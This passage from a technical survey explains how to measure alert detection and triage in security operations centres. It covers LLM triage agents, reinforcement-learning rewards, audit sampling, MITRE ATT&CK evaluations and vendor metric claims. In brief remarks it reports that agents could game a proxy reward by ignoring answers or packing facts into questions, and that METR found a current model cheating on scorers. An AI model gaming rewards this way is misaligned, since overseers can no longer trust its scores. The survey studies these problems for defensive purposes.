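In *I2C-GRPO*, Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model this way to investigate alerts about distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic from many machines. At each point in a recorded investigation, several large models proposed questions to ask next. Another model extracted the facts those questions were meant to find, and three models ranked the facts by importance. The agent earned credit for asking about facts on this list. With five facts, the weights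 are 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1, so the top fact is worth 45% of the total.

The agent was trained on one public dataset and tested on another. It wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless alerts, compared with 16.4% for GPT-5-mini, a larger commercial model without this training. The agent's F1 score was 0.869, which was 5.9 points higher than with equal weights for all the facts.

During training, however, nobody ran the agent's questions against the logs. Zloof and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is a proxy for a question's value, and that training never directly taught the agent when to stop. An agent could score well by asking about the right facts and then ignoring the answers, or by packing many facts into one question. The ranked list of facts is also uncertain, because a model asked to rank the same facts repeatedly did not always give the same order.

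Counting an agent's searches would take less work but be easier to game, since the agent can run useless ones. More searching also didn't reliably help the agents on ALERT-BENCH.

### Why agents dismiss real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues ran their five standard designs with the same model (GPT-4.1) and tools. The simplest design made up to three searches and answered in one pass. ReAct used each result to choose the next search, and Self-Consistency took a majority vote over three such investigations. Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification reviewed their own verdicts before answering. Every design missed at least 40% of attack alerts, and the simplest missed the fewest.

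The records of 6,235 investigations show three common failures:

- Agents treated empty searches as reassurance. When ReAct found no records at all, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something.
- Self-review made verdicts worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts and spoiled 79 correct ones. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and spoiled 132.
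- Agents didn't look harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although a dismissal usually ends the investigation. Four of the five designs had fewer successful searches before a dismissal.

An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. The figures don't prove that empty results caused the dismissals, because an attack that leaves few traces is also harder to recognise. But at least one design escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, so most of the misses were avoidable with the same tools.

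The replacement design, AIDA, gives these jobs to separate agents. A Strategist plans the searches and commits to a verdict. An Adversary challenges that verdict without seeing the Strategist's reasoning, and a Judge decides or asks for more evidence. To dismiss an alert, the Judge needs positive evidence of a harmless cause or a sufficiently complete search. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts and escalated about 12 harmless ones. It made more than twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

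The debate between agents probably contributed less to this improvement than one might expect from the design. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, always to cancel a mistaken escalation, so those reversals recovered no missed attacks. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. Better search instructions may therefore account for most of the reduction in missed attacks. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack, which may also have helped. In a second simulation with different attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

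### Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check

A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the model's answer with a known correct answer, so training doesn't need a human or another model to judge it. *Minerva* (2026) uses such rewards for threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. The program checks for an exact match when there is one right label, gives partial credit when labels have levels, such as an attack technique and its variants, and measures overlap when the answer is a list.

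*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* applied the idea to triage in a simulated network, where the true cause of every alert is known. The reward for the verdict was:

| Agent's answer | If the alert is an attack | If it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Close | −1 | +1 |
| Send for review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Call it an attack | +1 | −0.5 |

Smaller terms rewarded the agent for citing log entries that belonged to the attack and penalised it for citing entries it hadn't seen.

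The program can check every verdict, but the reward still reflects a choice about costs. If p is the probability of an attack, closing the alert earns an average of 1 − 2p points and review earns 0.5p, so closing earns more whenever p is below 40%. With the running example's prices, the threshold was 0.4%, a hundred times lower. To match that threshold, the penalty for closing an attack would have to be about 250 points instead of 1.

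The study first fine-tuned a small model on worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning. When training included every attack type, one run of reinforcement learning cut the share of attack alerts that the model wrongly closed from 27% to 16%. The study then withheld ten attack types from training and tested the model on them. The fine-tuned model wrongly closed 36% of these alerts, and all six reinforcement-learning runs raised that share, to between 43% and 86%. A second pass through the worked examples reduced it to 13%.

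One hypothesis in the study is that the model learned to close alerts whenever it estimated a fairly low probability of attack, and that its estimates were low for unfamiliar attacks. The study couldn't test this because the fine-tuned models stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, having learned to repeat the number used in all the worked examples.

Raising the penalty for closing an attack to five points had mixed results. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same alert, scores each relative to the others, and rescales the differences within each group to a standard size. If a group contains only closures and reviews, closing an attack gets the same rescaled score whether the penalty is one point or five. A designer who corrects the penalties in the reward therefore also has to check that the algorithm preserves their relative sizes. The experiment was small,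 and only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run contributed to learning.

Current models exploit scorers in other settings. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that its estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete changes greatly depending on how METR counts cheating.

### The share of alerts closed without a human

A buyer can count automatic closures without knowing which ones were right. If the target were to close 95% of the loose queue's 1,090 alerts, an agent could escalate only 54, so even a perfect agent would have to close at least 36 real ones.

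On ALERT-BENCH, Self-Consistency closed 91.5% of alerts, the most of any design, but missed 54% of the attacks. AIDA closed the fewest alerts, 81.6%, and missed 3% of the attacks. About 82% of the alerts were harmless, so AIDA closed roughly the right number. A buyer who required an agent to close 90% of alerts would have had to reject AIDA and choose an agent that missed at least 101 of the 225 attack alerts.

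The simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* shows the same reversal. The earlier stages detected 39 attacks and raised 114 alerts. The shares closed, shown below, are calculated from the published precision and false-alert counts.

| Triage | Alerts closed | False alerts left per day | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 71% | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
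| Gemini 4 | 62% | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
| Flash-lite with limits on what it may close | 53% | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |

Flash-lite ranks best of the three by closures, but it loses the most attacks. Counting lost attacks is also fairer than counting wrongly closed alerts, because an analyst may still see another alert from the same attack.

A SOC can limit the damage by fixing in advance which alerts an agent may close. In the study's complete system, a fixed policy sent every high-risk alert to analysts, and only 25 of the 127 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 lost none of those 25, but it lost four attacks on three newly generated simulations. This policy reduces the share of alerts the agent can close, so a buyer who wants this protection has to accept a lower closure target.

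### Recorded alerts, simulations and vendors' own tests

None of these figures comes from an agent deciding what to do with a live queue. The closest are from recordings of real alerts.

| System or benchmark | Alerts | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| CORTEX | Recorded in production SOCs | Its designers, four of the seven from the company Fluency Security |
| AIDR | Recorded, some of them in a production SOC | Zhao and colleagues, who designed it |
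| AIDA | Replayed logs of simulated attacks | Tsegai and colleagues, who designed it |
| AWS incident-response agent | Real incident patterns re-enacted in cloud accounts | Begimher and colleagues at AWS, which built it |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Simulated attacks on a fictional company | Wu and colleagues, on models from several companies |

ExCyTIn-Bench is the closest to an independent test, since most of the models it tested came from companies other than Microsoft. But each of its questions starts from a known attack, so it doesn't measure whether an agent can safely dismiss a harmless alert. Its scores also depend partly on alerts raised by other software. When Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables and left only the raw logs, GPT-4o's average reward fell from 0.260 to 0.213.

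The AWS agent's results look better than the human figures published beside them, which are 85% to 90% of attacks detected and 70% to 80% of harmless alerts dismissed. But those figures come from general operational data, not from analysts who worked on the same cases. About 60% of the benchmark's cases were attacks. If the agent kept the same error rates on the loose queue, it would escalate 87 real alerts and 266 harmless ones a day. Analysts would have two thirds fewer alerts to read, but only a quarter of the alerts they read would be real.

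Some published evidence is much weaker. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for a triage agent on six synthetic alerts. The hand-written rules it beat had a recall of 0.75, which on so few alerts is a difference of one detection. *CORTEX* mentions commercial products that advertise complete investigations and large gains in speed, but such claims don't show how many attacks the products dismissed.

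Sophos's figures for AACT come from live use, but AACT doesn't search for evidence. A comparable trial of a language-model agent would also need people to check a sample of the alerts it closed.

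## Measuring the attacks that were missed

Because of the selective-labels problem, a triage agent's own records can't show how many of the alerts it closed were attacks. The estimate has to come from a source the agent doesn't control. A SOC can have people check a random sample of the closed alerts, or plant attacks and count how many the agent catches.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit has four steps:

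1. Define a pool, such as every alert that software or analysts closed last week, or every event that raised no alert.
2. Draw n items at random from the N items in the pool.
3. Have an analyst investigate each one without seeing the earlier verdict or score.
4. If the analyst finds k attacks, estimate the number of misses in the pool as N × k/n.

The pool can include a muted rule's alerts only if the SOC keeps running the rule in the background and stores the matches.

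In the earlier example of automatic closure, a model closed 1,000 alerts of one kind each month, and 20 of them were real. Auditing 50 of the closed alerts each month would find one attack on average, with about a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first month and 95% within three months. At $20 an alert, the audit costs $1,000 a month, while the misses cost $100,000.

An audit that finds no attacks still gives an upper bound on the share of attacks in the pool. If that share is p, the probability that n random items include no attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

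If 50 audited alerts include no attacks, the true share of attacks could still be as high as 6%. To show that the share is below 0.4%, the level at which reading these alerts becomes worthwhile, the SOC would need about 750 clean alerts, or 15 months of audits. A small audit can therefore quickly expose a rule that closes many real attacks, but showing that a rule is safe takes much longer.

### Sampling by score

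Events that never raised an alert are much harder to audit. At the strict setting of the running example, 999,840 events a day raise no alert, and 40 of them belong to attacks. Random sampling would therefore find a miss about once in 25,000 events. Ten analysts who each investigate 30 events a day would need 83 days on average to find one. If they checked 300 events and found no attacks, the upper bound on the share of attack events among those that raised no alert would be 1%, or nearly 10,000 missed attack events a day.

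The classifier's scores show where to look. The 930 events that only the loose setting would flag include 30 of the 40 misses, or one in 31. In *stratified* sampling, the SOC divides the pool into groups by score, samples each group separately and adds up the estimates:

estimated misses = N₁k₁/n₁ + N₂k₂/n₂ + …

The ten analysts read the strict setting's 160 alerts and have time for 140 more events. Suppose they audit 100 of the 930 events and 40 of the rest. They will find about three misses among the 100, which gives an estimate of 930 × 3/100, or about 28, misses among the 930. One day's estimate is typically off by about 16, but the average over ten days is typically off by only about 5 if the miss rate stays the same.

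The audit will rarely find the other 10 misses, which score low at both settings. They make up about one in 100,000 of the 998,910 events in this group, so analysts who review 40 of these events a day would find one roughly every seven years. Their estimate for the group would be zero until then, and would jump to about 25,000 on the day they found one. Even a year without a find would leave an upper bound of about 200 missed events a day, twenty times the true number. The audit is therefore a good check on whether the strict threshold is too strict, but a poor way to measure attacks that the classifier misses at both settings.

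Auditors also make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the attacks they sample, the estimate will be a fifth too low. Their false alarms distort the estimate more when missed attacks are rare. An auditor who wrongly labels 1% of harmless events as attacks would report about 250 false misses for every real one in a random sample of the unflagged events. Axelsson's base-rate argument also applies to audits, so a SOC should confirm each apparent miss with other evidence before using it to estimate the total.

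### Planting attacks

Planting attacks, as the NCSC recommends, can expose missed attacks that the detector scored too low for an audit to find. It gives defenders of a working network a small part of what a simulator provides, which is a complete record of the attacks.

| Method | What happens | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Testers covertly imitate an intruder | Whether the SOC notices and stops a whole attack | Most techniques, since each exercise follows only a few routes |
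| Purple team | Testers attack openly and go through the results with the defenders | Whether sensors and rules pick up each technique | Whether analysts would notice without being told |
| Automated attack simulation | Software runs a library of attack steps again and again | Which steps the security tools block or report | Human judgement, and any step outside the library |
| Decoy credentials | The SOC leaves a username and password that nobody has a reason to use | Whether a real intruder has found and tried them | Intruders who never come across them |

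Red-team exercises are the most realistic, but they produce few data. A SOC that catches all ten attacks in a series of exercises could still be missing up to 26% of attacks like those. (With so few attacks, the rule of three gives a slightly high 30%.)

Decoy credentials provide evidence about real intruders, because the SOC plants a target rather than an attack. Almost any use of a decoy is suspicious, whatever score the classifier gave it. Suppose decoys expose eight intrusions over several years, and the detector had independently flagged five of them. That suggests a detection rate of 5/8. If the detector found 20 intrusions altogether, the estimated total is 20 × 8/5, or 32, of which it missed 12.

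Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many animals from a first catch turn up in a second. The method assumes that the two ways of being caught are independent. A clumsy intruder is probably more likely both to set off the detector and to try the decoy, which would make the detector look better than it is. The Illinois centre's eleven recent attacks would also have been too few for a useful estimate.

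### Why a test result may not carry over

The detection rate in a test is an average over the techniques the testers chose. If technique j makes up a share w_j of the planted attacks and the SOC detects it with probability D_j, the test measures the sum of w_j × D_j. Real attackers use the techniques in different proportions, and an attacker who knows the defence can pick the one with the lowest D_j.

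Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports results from simulations on working networks in the first half of 2026. The results come from Picus Labs, part of a company that sells automated attack simulation. One of the tools simulated was Mimikatz, which steals passwords and other credentials. Security tools blocked it 94% of the time when it read the memory of the Windows process that handles logins, 17% when it read other parts of memory, and 3% when it read the registry, where Windows stores settings.

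A test of only the first method would give a blocking rate of 94%, and a test with equal numbers of all three would give 38%. An attacker who chose the best method would be blocked 3% of the time. Detection rates depend on the choice of techniques in the same way. The 94% also applies to a single known build of the attack tool, and recompiling it changes the fingerprint that many security tools look for.

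Picus found a similar gap between stages of an attack. Defences blocked 69% of attacker actions on average in its main simulations, but only 37% in a separate test that started inside the network. In that test, they stopped 85% to 90% of attempts to gain privileges or move between machines, but only about 10% of attempts to map the network. The averages come from the company's own tests and may not represent other organisations, but the differences between techniques are large enough to take seriously.

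### How MITRE counted detections

The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations are a prominent public test of security products against planted attacks. MITRE is a non-profit American research organisation, and ATT&CK is its catalogue of attackers' techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, grouped by tactic, which is the attacker's purpose. In each round, MITRE imitates one or more known attacker groups on a test network where a vendor has installed its product. Most of the products are endpoint detection and response (EDR) systems, which monitor individual computers and servers.

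Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, analysed the four rounds from 2018 to 2022. MITRE divided each attack into substeps and recorded what the product showed for each one. In the 2022 round, the categories were:

- None: the product had no data on the substep.
- Telemetry: it recorded the event but didn't flag it as malicious.
- General: it flagged the event.
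- Tactic: it also identified the attacker's purpose.
- Technique: it identified both the purpose and the method.

MITRE called the number of substeps in any category except "none" *visibility*, and the number in the last three categories *analytic coverage*. Earlier rounds also had a *detection count*, which could include several detections of the same substep. In the 2020 round, 29 products made 7,350 detections, an average of 253 each, although the attack had only 174 substeps. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* points out that converting that count to a percentage could give more than 100%. From 2022, MITRE recorded only the most informative detection of each substep.

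MITRE publishes no scores or rankings, so vendors worked out their own. After the 2020 round, CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection coverage. The figures collected by Shen and colleagues allow at least three different results for its product:

| What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|
| A detected step, by CrowdStrike's count | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| A visible substep | 152 of 174 (87%) |
| A substep that raised an alarm | 64 of 174 (37%) |

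The last figure is approximate, because another score in the same paper implies about 40%. It is not a bad result in itself, since a SOC needs only one good alert, early enough, to stop an attack. But a buyer who saw only "100%" could not know that more than half of the visible substeps had triggered no alert.

Tests that let products block the attack show why timing matters. In one test from the 2022 round, the attacker logged in with stolen credentials, then downloaded and ran a malicious program. Twenty-one of the 22 products eventually blocked the attack, but only about half did so when the program ran and contacted the attacker's server. The others blocked it only once the program was collecting information about the system.

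Shen and colleagues also found that results did not always carry over from one round to the next. Every product in the 2020 round detected the technique "Archive Collected Data", in which an attacker packs up files before stealing them. In 2022, only one product in 30 did. The two rounds used different ways of archiving the files, so a product that detected one could miss the other.

### Preparing for the test

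IT-Administrator calls the evaluations an open-book test because MITRE announces months in advance which attackers it will imitate, and vendors can tune their products accordingly. It quotes a marketer at the security company Exabeam who describes a "MITRE mode" with settings that nobody would use in normal operation. Lex Crumpton of MITRE told Dark Reading, in *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*, that vendors receive a document on techniques and scope but don't know which techniques MITRE will choose.

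Vendors can also change their products during the evaluation. In 2024 they had a day after the first detection test to do so, for example by adding detection rules, according to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*. MITRE marks detections that appear only after such a change. These detections show that the vendor can tune the product to catch an attack it has already seen, but they are weak evidence that it will catch the next one.

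Crumpton describes the evaluations as a purple-team collaboration, and this preparation makes sense if the aim is to improve the products. It becomes a problem when vendors advertise the results as a measure of how well their products would catch an unknown intruder.

Until 2024 the results also did not penalise false alarms, so a product that flagged every event on the network would have achieved full analytic coverage. Shen and colleagues wanted to analyse false alarms but could not, because MITRE had not published how many there were.

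### False positives and alert volume in 2024

The 2024 round had 19 participants and imitated two ransomware groups and North Korean attacks on Apple computers. MITRE now mixed harmless activity into the test and counted both false positives and alerts. *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, a post from the market research company Forrester, explains that these changes made it harder for vendors to do well by alerting on everything, which had skewed earlier results.

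William Booth, who ran the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors had detected 100% of the attack activity but had a false-positive rate of 90%. That rate is probably the share of planted harmless actions that a product flagged. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) reports that there were 20 such actions, so a 90% rate would mean that a product flagged 18.

Twenty actions are enough to identify a product that flags nearly everything, but far too few to compare good products. In the running example, the loose setting raises ten times as many false alerts over a full day as the strict one, but on 20 ordinary events both would almost certainly raise none. Microsoft advertised "zero false positives" in the 2024 round. Even if the 20 actions had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 14%.

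Forrester reports that one product raised more than a million alerts in three attack scenarios. The total number of high- or critical-severity alerts ranged from fewer than 10 to more than 5,000 across products.

The new figures gave vendors new ways to compare their products. ThreatDown compared its 504 alerts with an average of 60,520, which suggests that a typical product raises 120 times as many. But if one of the 19 products raised over a million alerts, the other 18 averaged at most about 8,300. Bitdefender (2024) compared its average of three alerts with a median of 209 for the other products. The announcements don't establish that both companies counted alerts in the same way, but if they did, ThreatDown's 504 would be above the median.

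Vendors also kept claiming 100% detection. SentinelOne (2024) advertised complete detection with 88% less noise, and Microsoft claimed 100% technique-level detection "for Linux and macOS threats", which left out the Windows part of the test. The new measures gave buyers better information, but vendors still chose which figures to advertise.

### Large vendors leave in 2025

Three of the largest participants withdrew from the 2025 round of the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations. Microsoft announced its decision on 13 June (Selvaraj, 2025, *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*), and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September. All three said they wanted to use the resources elsewhere, mainly for product development. Techzine reports 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

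The companies' statements may not fully explain why they withdrew. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's Charles Clancy agreed that taking part requires a lot of resources and conceded that his team may have made the 2025 test too hard. MITRE had also stopped holding the forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives. A product manager at another security company pointed to the counting of alerts as a reason. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, described the tests as "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security.

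Vendors may not have left only because MITRE had begun to count noise. The three companies that left in 2025 had all advertised excellent results the year before, and Palo Alto Networks even mentioned its two rounds of 100% technique-level detection in its withdrawal statement. A company with a perfect score has little to gain from another round and something to lose from a harder test. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2024) attributes the ten-vendor drop in 2024 to the harmless activity in the test, arguing that it stopped companies from using aggressive settings, but this was a participant's view of its competitors.

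Voluntary testing also creates a selective-labels problem, because buyers see results only for products whose makers expect to benefit. MITRE's 2025 round put more weight on alerts that analysts can act on, but the results don't cover the three companies that left (MITRE, 2025). Vendors can choose other tests. Poireault (2026) reported in September that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos were among those joining a testing programme run by SE Labs. AV-Comparatives (2026) also tests how products respond to harmless administrative work, but it names only the products that pass (nine in 2026), so a buyer can't tell a product that failed from one that never entered.

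### ATT&CK coverage

Many organisations use an even simpler measure, ATT&CK coverage, which is the share of ATT&CK's techniques for which a product has at least one detection rule. They can calculate it without running an attack. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* cites a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. For that paper, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the rules of three commercial products as of October 2022, when ATT&CK had 191 techniques.

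| Product | Coverage, all rules | Coverage, high-risk rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 55% | Not available |
| Splunk | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 48% | 26% |

The vendors assign the risk scores to help analysts decide which alerts to read first. About half of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage therefore depended on rules whose alerts a busy SOC would probably read last.

Full coverage would not be a sensible goal either. Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues judged the available detection methods ineffective for 21 of these, and MITRE warns of this for 14. Others happen outside what an endpoint product can monitor, such as when an attacker studies a company's social media. A vendor could raise its coverage figure by writing rules for the 21 anyway, but this would produce more false alerts.

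Vendors could also raise coverage by changing labels. One Splunk rule has six technique labels, so it can count towards six techniques. Splunk and Elastic have almost identical rules for suspicious use of a Windows network tool, but Splunk labels its rule as a technique for stealing data, while Elastic labels its rule as a technique for controlling the machine. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular malware or groups of attackers, that at least two of the products had rules for. The products had no technique label in common for 19 of these threats, and their labels matched completely for only one.

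Virkud and colleagues found no evidence that vendors had inflated their coverage in these ways, and the products' modest coverage suggests that no vendor was trying to cover everything. MITRE also tells users not to treat the techniques as a checklist. But a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often read 90% coverage as "90% secure".

The Mimikatz results show how wrong that reading can be. Stealing credentials from the login process and stealing them from the registry both fall under one ATT&CK technique, "OS Credential Dumping". A product with a single rule for the first method would count as covering the technique, even if it never detected the second.

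## Writing an objective and keeping it valid

A customer who reads 90% coverage as "90% secure" is treating one figure as the whole objective. A written specification makes this mistake harder to make, because the SOC records its goal, limits and checks before anyone starts tuning. Hicks and colleagues advise designers of defence agents to define the problem, constraints and success criteria before modelling anything, and to justify the reward in writing. The same order suits a detector or a triage team. For each line of the specification, it helps to imagine a system that improves its result on that line by any means available.

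### Metrics in pairs

According to Forrester's *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)*, a metric is useful only when read alongside a related one, such as detection accuracy with mean time to detect. If alerts are accurate but slow, the SOC may be able to raise them sooner with less context. Comparing the two metrics helps when tuning a rule, but a SOC can improve both by no longer trying to detect subtle attacks.

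The second figure therefore has to get worse when someone games the first.

| Figure | Easy way to improve it | Figure to read beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | Raise the threshold or mute rules | Misses estimated from an audit |
| Time to close an alert | Close alerts unread | Share of closed cases reopened |
| Share of alerts closed by software | Close doubtful alerts | Share of attacks in a random sample of closures |
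| Attacks with at least one correct alert | Flag one obvious step | Share of the attack's other steps found |

Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) use a pair like the last one in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*. They retested detectors that search records of program activity, the kind Moon and colleagues audited. Several found the attacks but identified too few of the malicious processes to help an investigator.

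Reopened cases are a limited check on closing time. If an analyst closes a real attack unread and nobody notices, the case stays closed and counts as a fast closure. The number of reopened cases means little unless a second analyst reinvestigates a random sample of closed cases.

### A floor on detection

A manager may want to combine several metrics into one score, but the weights are hard to defend. The triage policy in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* learns from a reward that gives 60% of the weight to coverage, 20% to speed and 20% to false positives.

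If a SOC scored the two settings of the running example as 0.6 × detection rate + 0.4 × the cut in alerts compared with the loose setting, the loose setting would score 0.54 and the strict one 0.36 + 0.34, or 0.70. The strict setting would win even though it misses four times as many attack events and detection has the larger weight. The loose setting wins only if detection has more than 74% of the weight, and few managers could explain why the weight should be 80% rather than 70%.

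A hard constraint stops the SOC from trading detection for savings elsewhere. With A for the hours analysts spend and D for the detection rate, the objective becomes

minimise A, subject to D ≥ 85%.

This is Neyman-Pearson classification with the cap on missed attacks instead of false alarms. Only the loose setting meets that cap, so the strict one is not an option, no matter how much work it would save.

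A system strongly optimised for this objective will settle just above 85%, because the objective doesn't reward detection beyond the floor. The floor should therefore be a detection rate the SOC can accept. The system could also meet the floor while missing every attack of a rare kind. If 90 of a day's 100 attack events were password guesses and ten were data theft, catching only the guesses would give a detection rate of 90%. Setting a separate floor for each serious type of attack prevents this, but the SOC then needs enough test cases of each type.

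The constraint in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation* caps the harmless share of escalated alerts but sets no minimum for detection, so a policy could meet it by escalating a single obvious attack. The learned policy kept a harmless share of zero for up to about 11,000 alerts. The test data contained 37,205 threats, so those alerts could include at most 30% of them. The harmless share of zero also depends on counting clusters of similar alerts. When alerts are counted individually, half of the policy's top 10,487 were harmless, about the same share as in the whole test set. The study's reason for preferring the count by cluster is that many alerts have tied scores, but an analyst would have to read the individual alerts.

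### Measures withheld from tuning

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 machine-learning papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. Data snooping, in which a model benefits from information it would not have in practice, affected 73% of the papers. They recommend setting the test data aside during collection, storing it separately until the final evaluation, and choosing thresholds on data separate from both the training and test sets.

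Even choosing between finished systems can make a test score misleadingly high. Suppose 20 versions of a detector each catch 80% of attacks, and a developer tests them all on the same 50 planted attacks. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 90% by luck. A SOC should therefore hide some test attacks from both the vendor and the SOC's own tuning staff. Once they have seen the results and changed the system, the SOC needs new attacks.

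Guerra and colleagues kept the test period out of training, model selection and threshold setting. On several key measures, a plain list of the program names and paths seen in training matched or beat the learned detectors they had selected. The added complexity of the learned models brought little benefit on most of the datasets.

Test data are harder to withhold from language models, since their training data may already include them. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models in security and software engineering. All had at least one of nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. In an experiment, leaking a fifth of the test data into fine-tuning raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025), on finding vulnerabilities in software, points out that nobody can remove what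 a pretrained model has learned from past data. A fair test has to use events from after the model's training data end.

### Training on the past and testing on later data

Researchers often shuffle their data and test a classifier on a random part of it. The classifier may then train on one variant of a malicious program and be tested on an earlier one, which can't happen in use. In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. When they trained two published classifiers on the 2014 apps and tested them on apps from the next two years, the F1 scores fell from 0.91 to 0.58 and from 0.83 to 0.32.

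They set three conditions for a realistic test:

1. Every training example is older than every test example.
2. In each test period, the harmless and malicious examples come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
3. The share of malicious examples in the test matches the share in real use.

To compare classifiers that decay at different speeds, they compute the area under time. If f₁ to f_N are a classifier's scores in N successive periods, then

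AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ (f_k + f_{k+1})/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1.

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7.

Those figures describe Android malware from a decade ago, but later work has found similar drops. The extended *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 apps over five years and again found that performance could fall by up to 50%, although change over time mattered less for Windows programs and PDF files. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), the model that relied most on sequences of events scored highest on shuffled data, at 0.99, but fell the most in a stricter test, to 0.87. In *SEROA* (2026), three pretrained models that identify services from encrypted traffic dropped to roughly 75% when the data were split by time. Public data remain a bottleneck because few datasets show how networks and attackers change,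 according to *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026).

An average can also hide a bad period. The smart-grid study reports its result over eight time-ordered splits as 0.88 ± 0.06, with a worst value of 0.77. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) reports each model's worst period as its floor. A SOC could also report its worst month and the type of attack it detects worst. Small groups can produce bad results by chance, so each month and attack type needs enough cases. Pendlebury and colleagues aimed for at least 1,000 apps in each period.

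Constraints can also fail over time. Pendlebury and colleagues tuned one classifier to catch as much malware as possible with a false-positive rate of at most 5%, using only data from the training year. Tuning raised its average detection rate on later apps from 0.48 to 0.74, but the tuned classifier wrongly flagged 3,728 of roughly 65,000 harmless apps, nearly 6%. Anyone who tunes a classifier to meet a limit on old data should leave a margin and keep checking that the limit holds on new data.

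### Referring uncertain cases to an analyst

A system that has learned to defer passes a case to a person when its own decision would probably cost more. Let q be the probability that an alert is an attack, c the cost of an investigation, m the chance that the analyst misses a real attack, and C_act the cost of acting on a harmless alert, for instance by cutting off an employee's computer. C_FN is the cost of a missed attack, as before. If analysts don't act on harmless alerts by mistake, the system should refer the alert when

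c + q × m × C_FN < min{q × C_FN, (1 − q) × C_act}.

The two terms on the right are the costs of closing the alert and of acting without consulting an analyst. Suppose an investigation costs $20, a missed attack $5,000 and a needless disconnection $500. If analysts make no mistakes, the system should close alerts when the probability of an attack is below 0.4%, act when it is above 96% and refer the rest. If analysts miss one attack in ten, the system should act on its own above 48%, because an analyst might miss an attack that the system refers.

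The model in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows the same effect for a whole queue. When the simulated analysts review all alerts instead of 12%, the false-alarm rate falls from 0.126 to 0.007, but the detection rate also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885. Detection falls because the analysts recognise only 90% of attacks and, under full review, must confirm every detection.

A referral can also cost more than the analyst's salary for the time it takes, because it can displace another alert. In the loose queue, with 300 investigations a day, the displaced alert has a 3.2% chance of being real. At $5,000 a miss, skipping it has an expected cost of about $161, so c should be $161 instead of $20. Each referral should therefore count against the alert budget.

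The approach also depends on the classifier being uncertain about the right cases. Pendlebury and colleagues let their two classifiers set aside doubtful apps for manual inspection. One set aside 10,283 apps, and its AUT rose from 0.577 to 0.717. The other set aside 3,595, and its AUT fell from 0.317 to 0.280. Labelling the 709 most uncertain apps and retraining on them raised the classifiers' AUTs to 0.708 and 0.456, respectively. Where retraining is possible, labelling a few well-chosen cases may help more than referring many for manual inspection.

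### What should trigger a review

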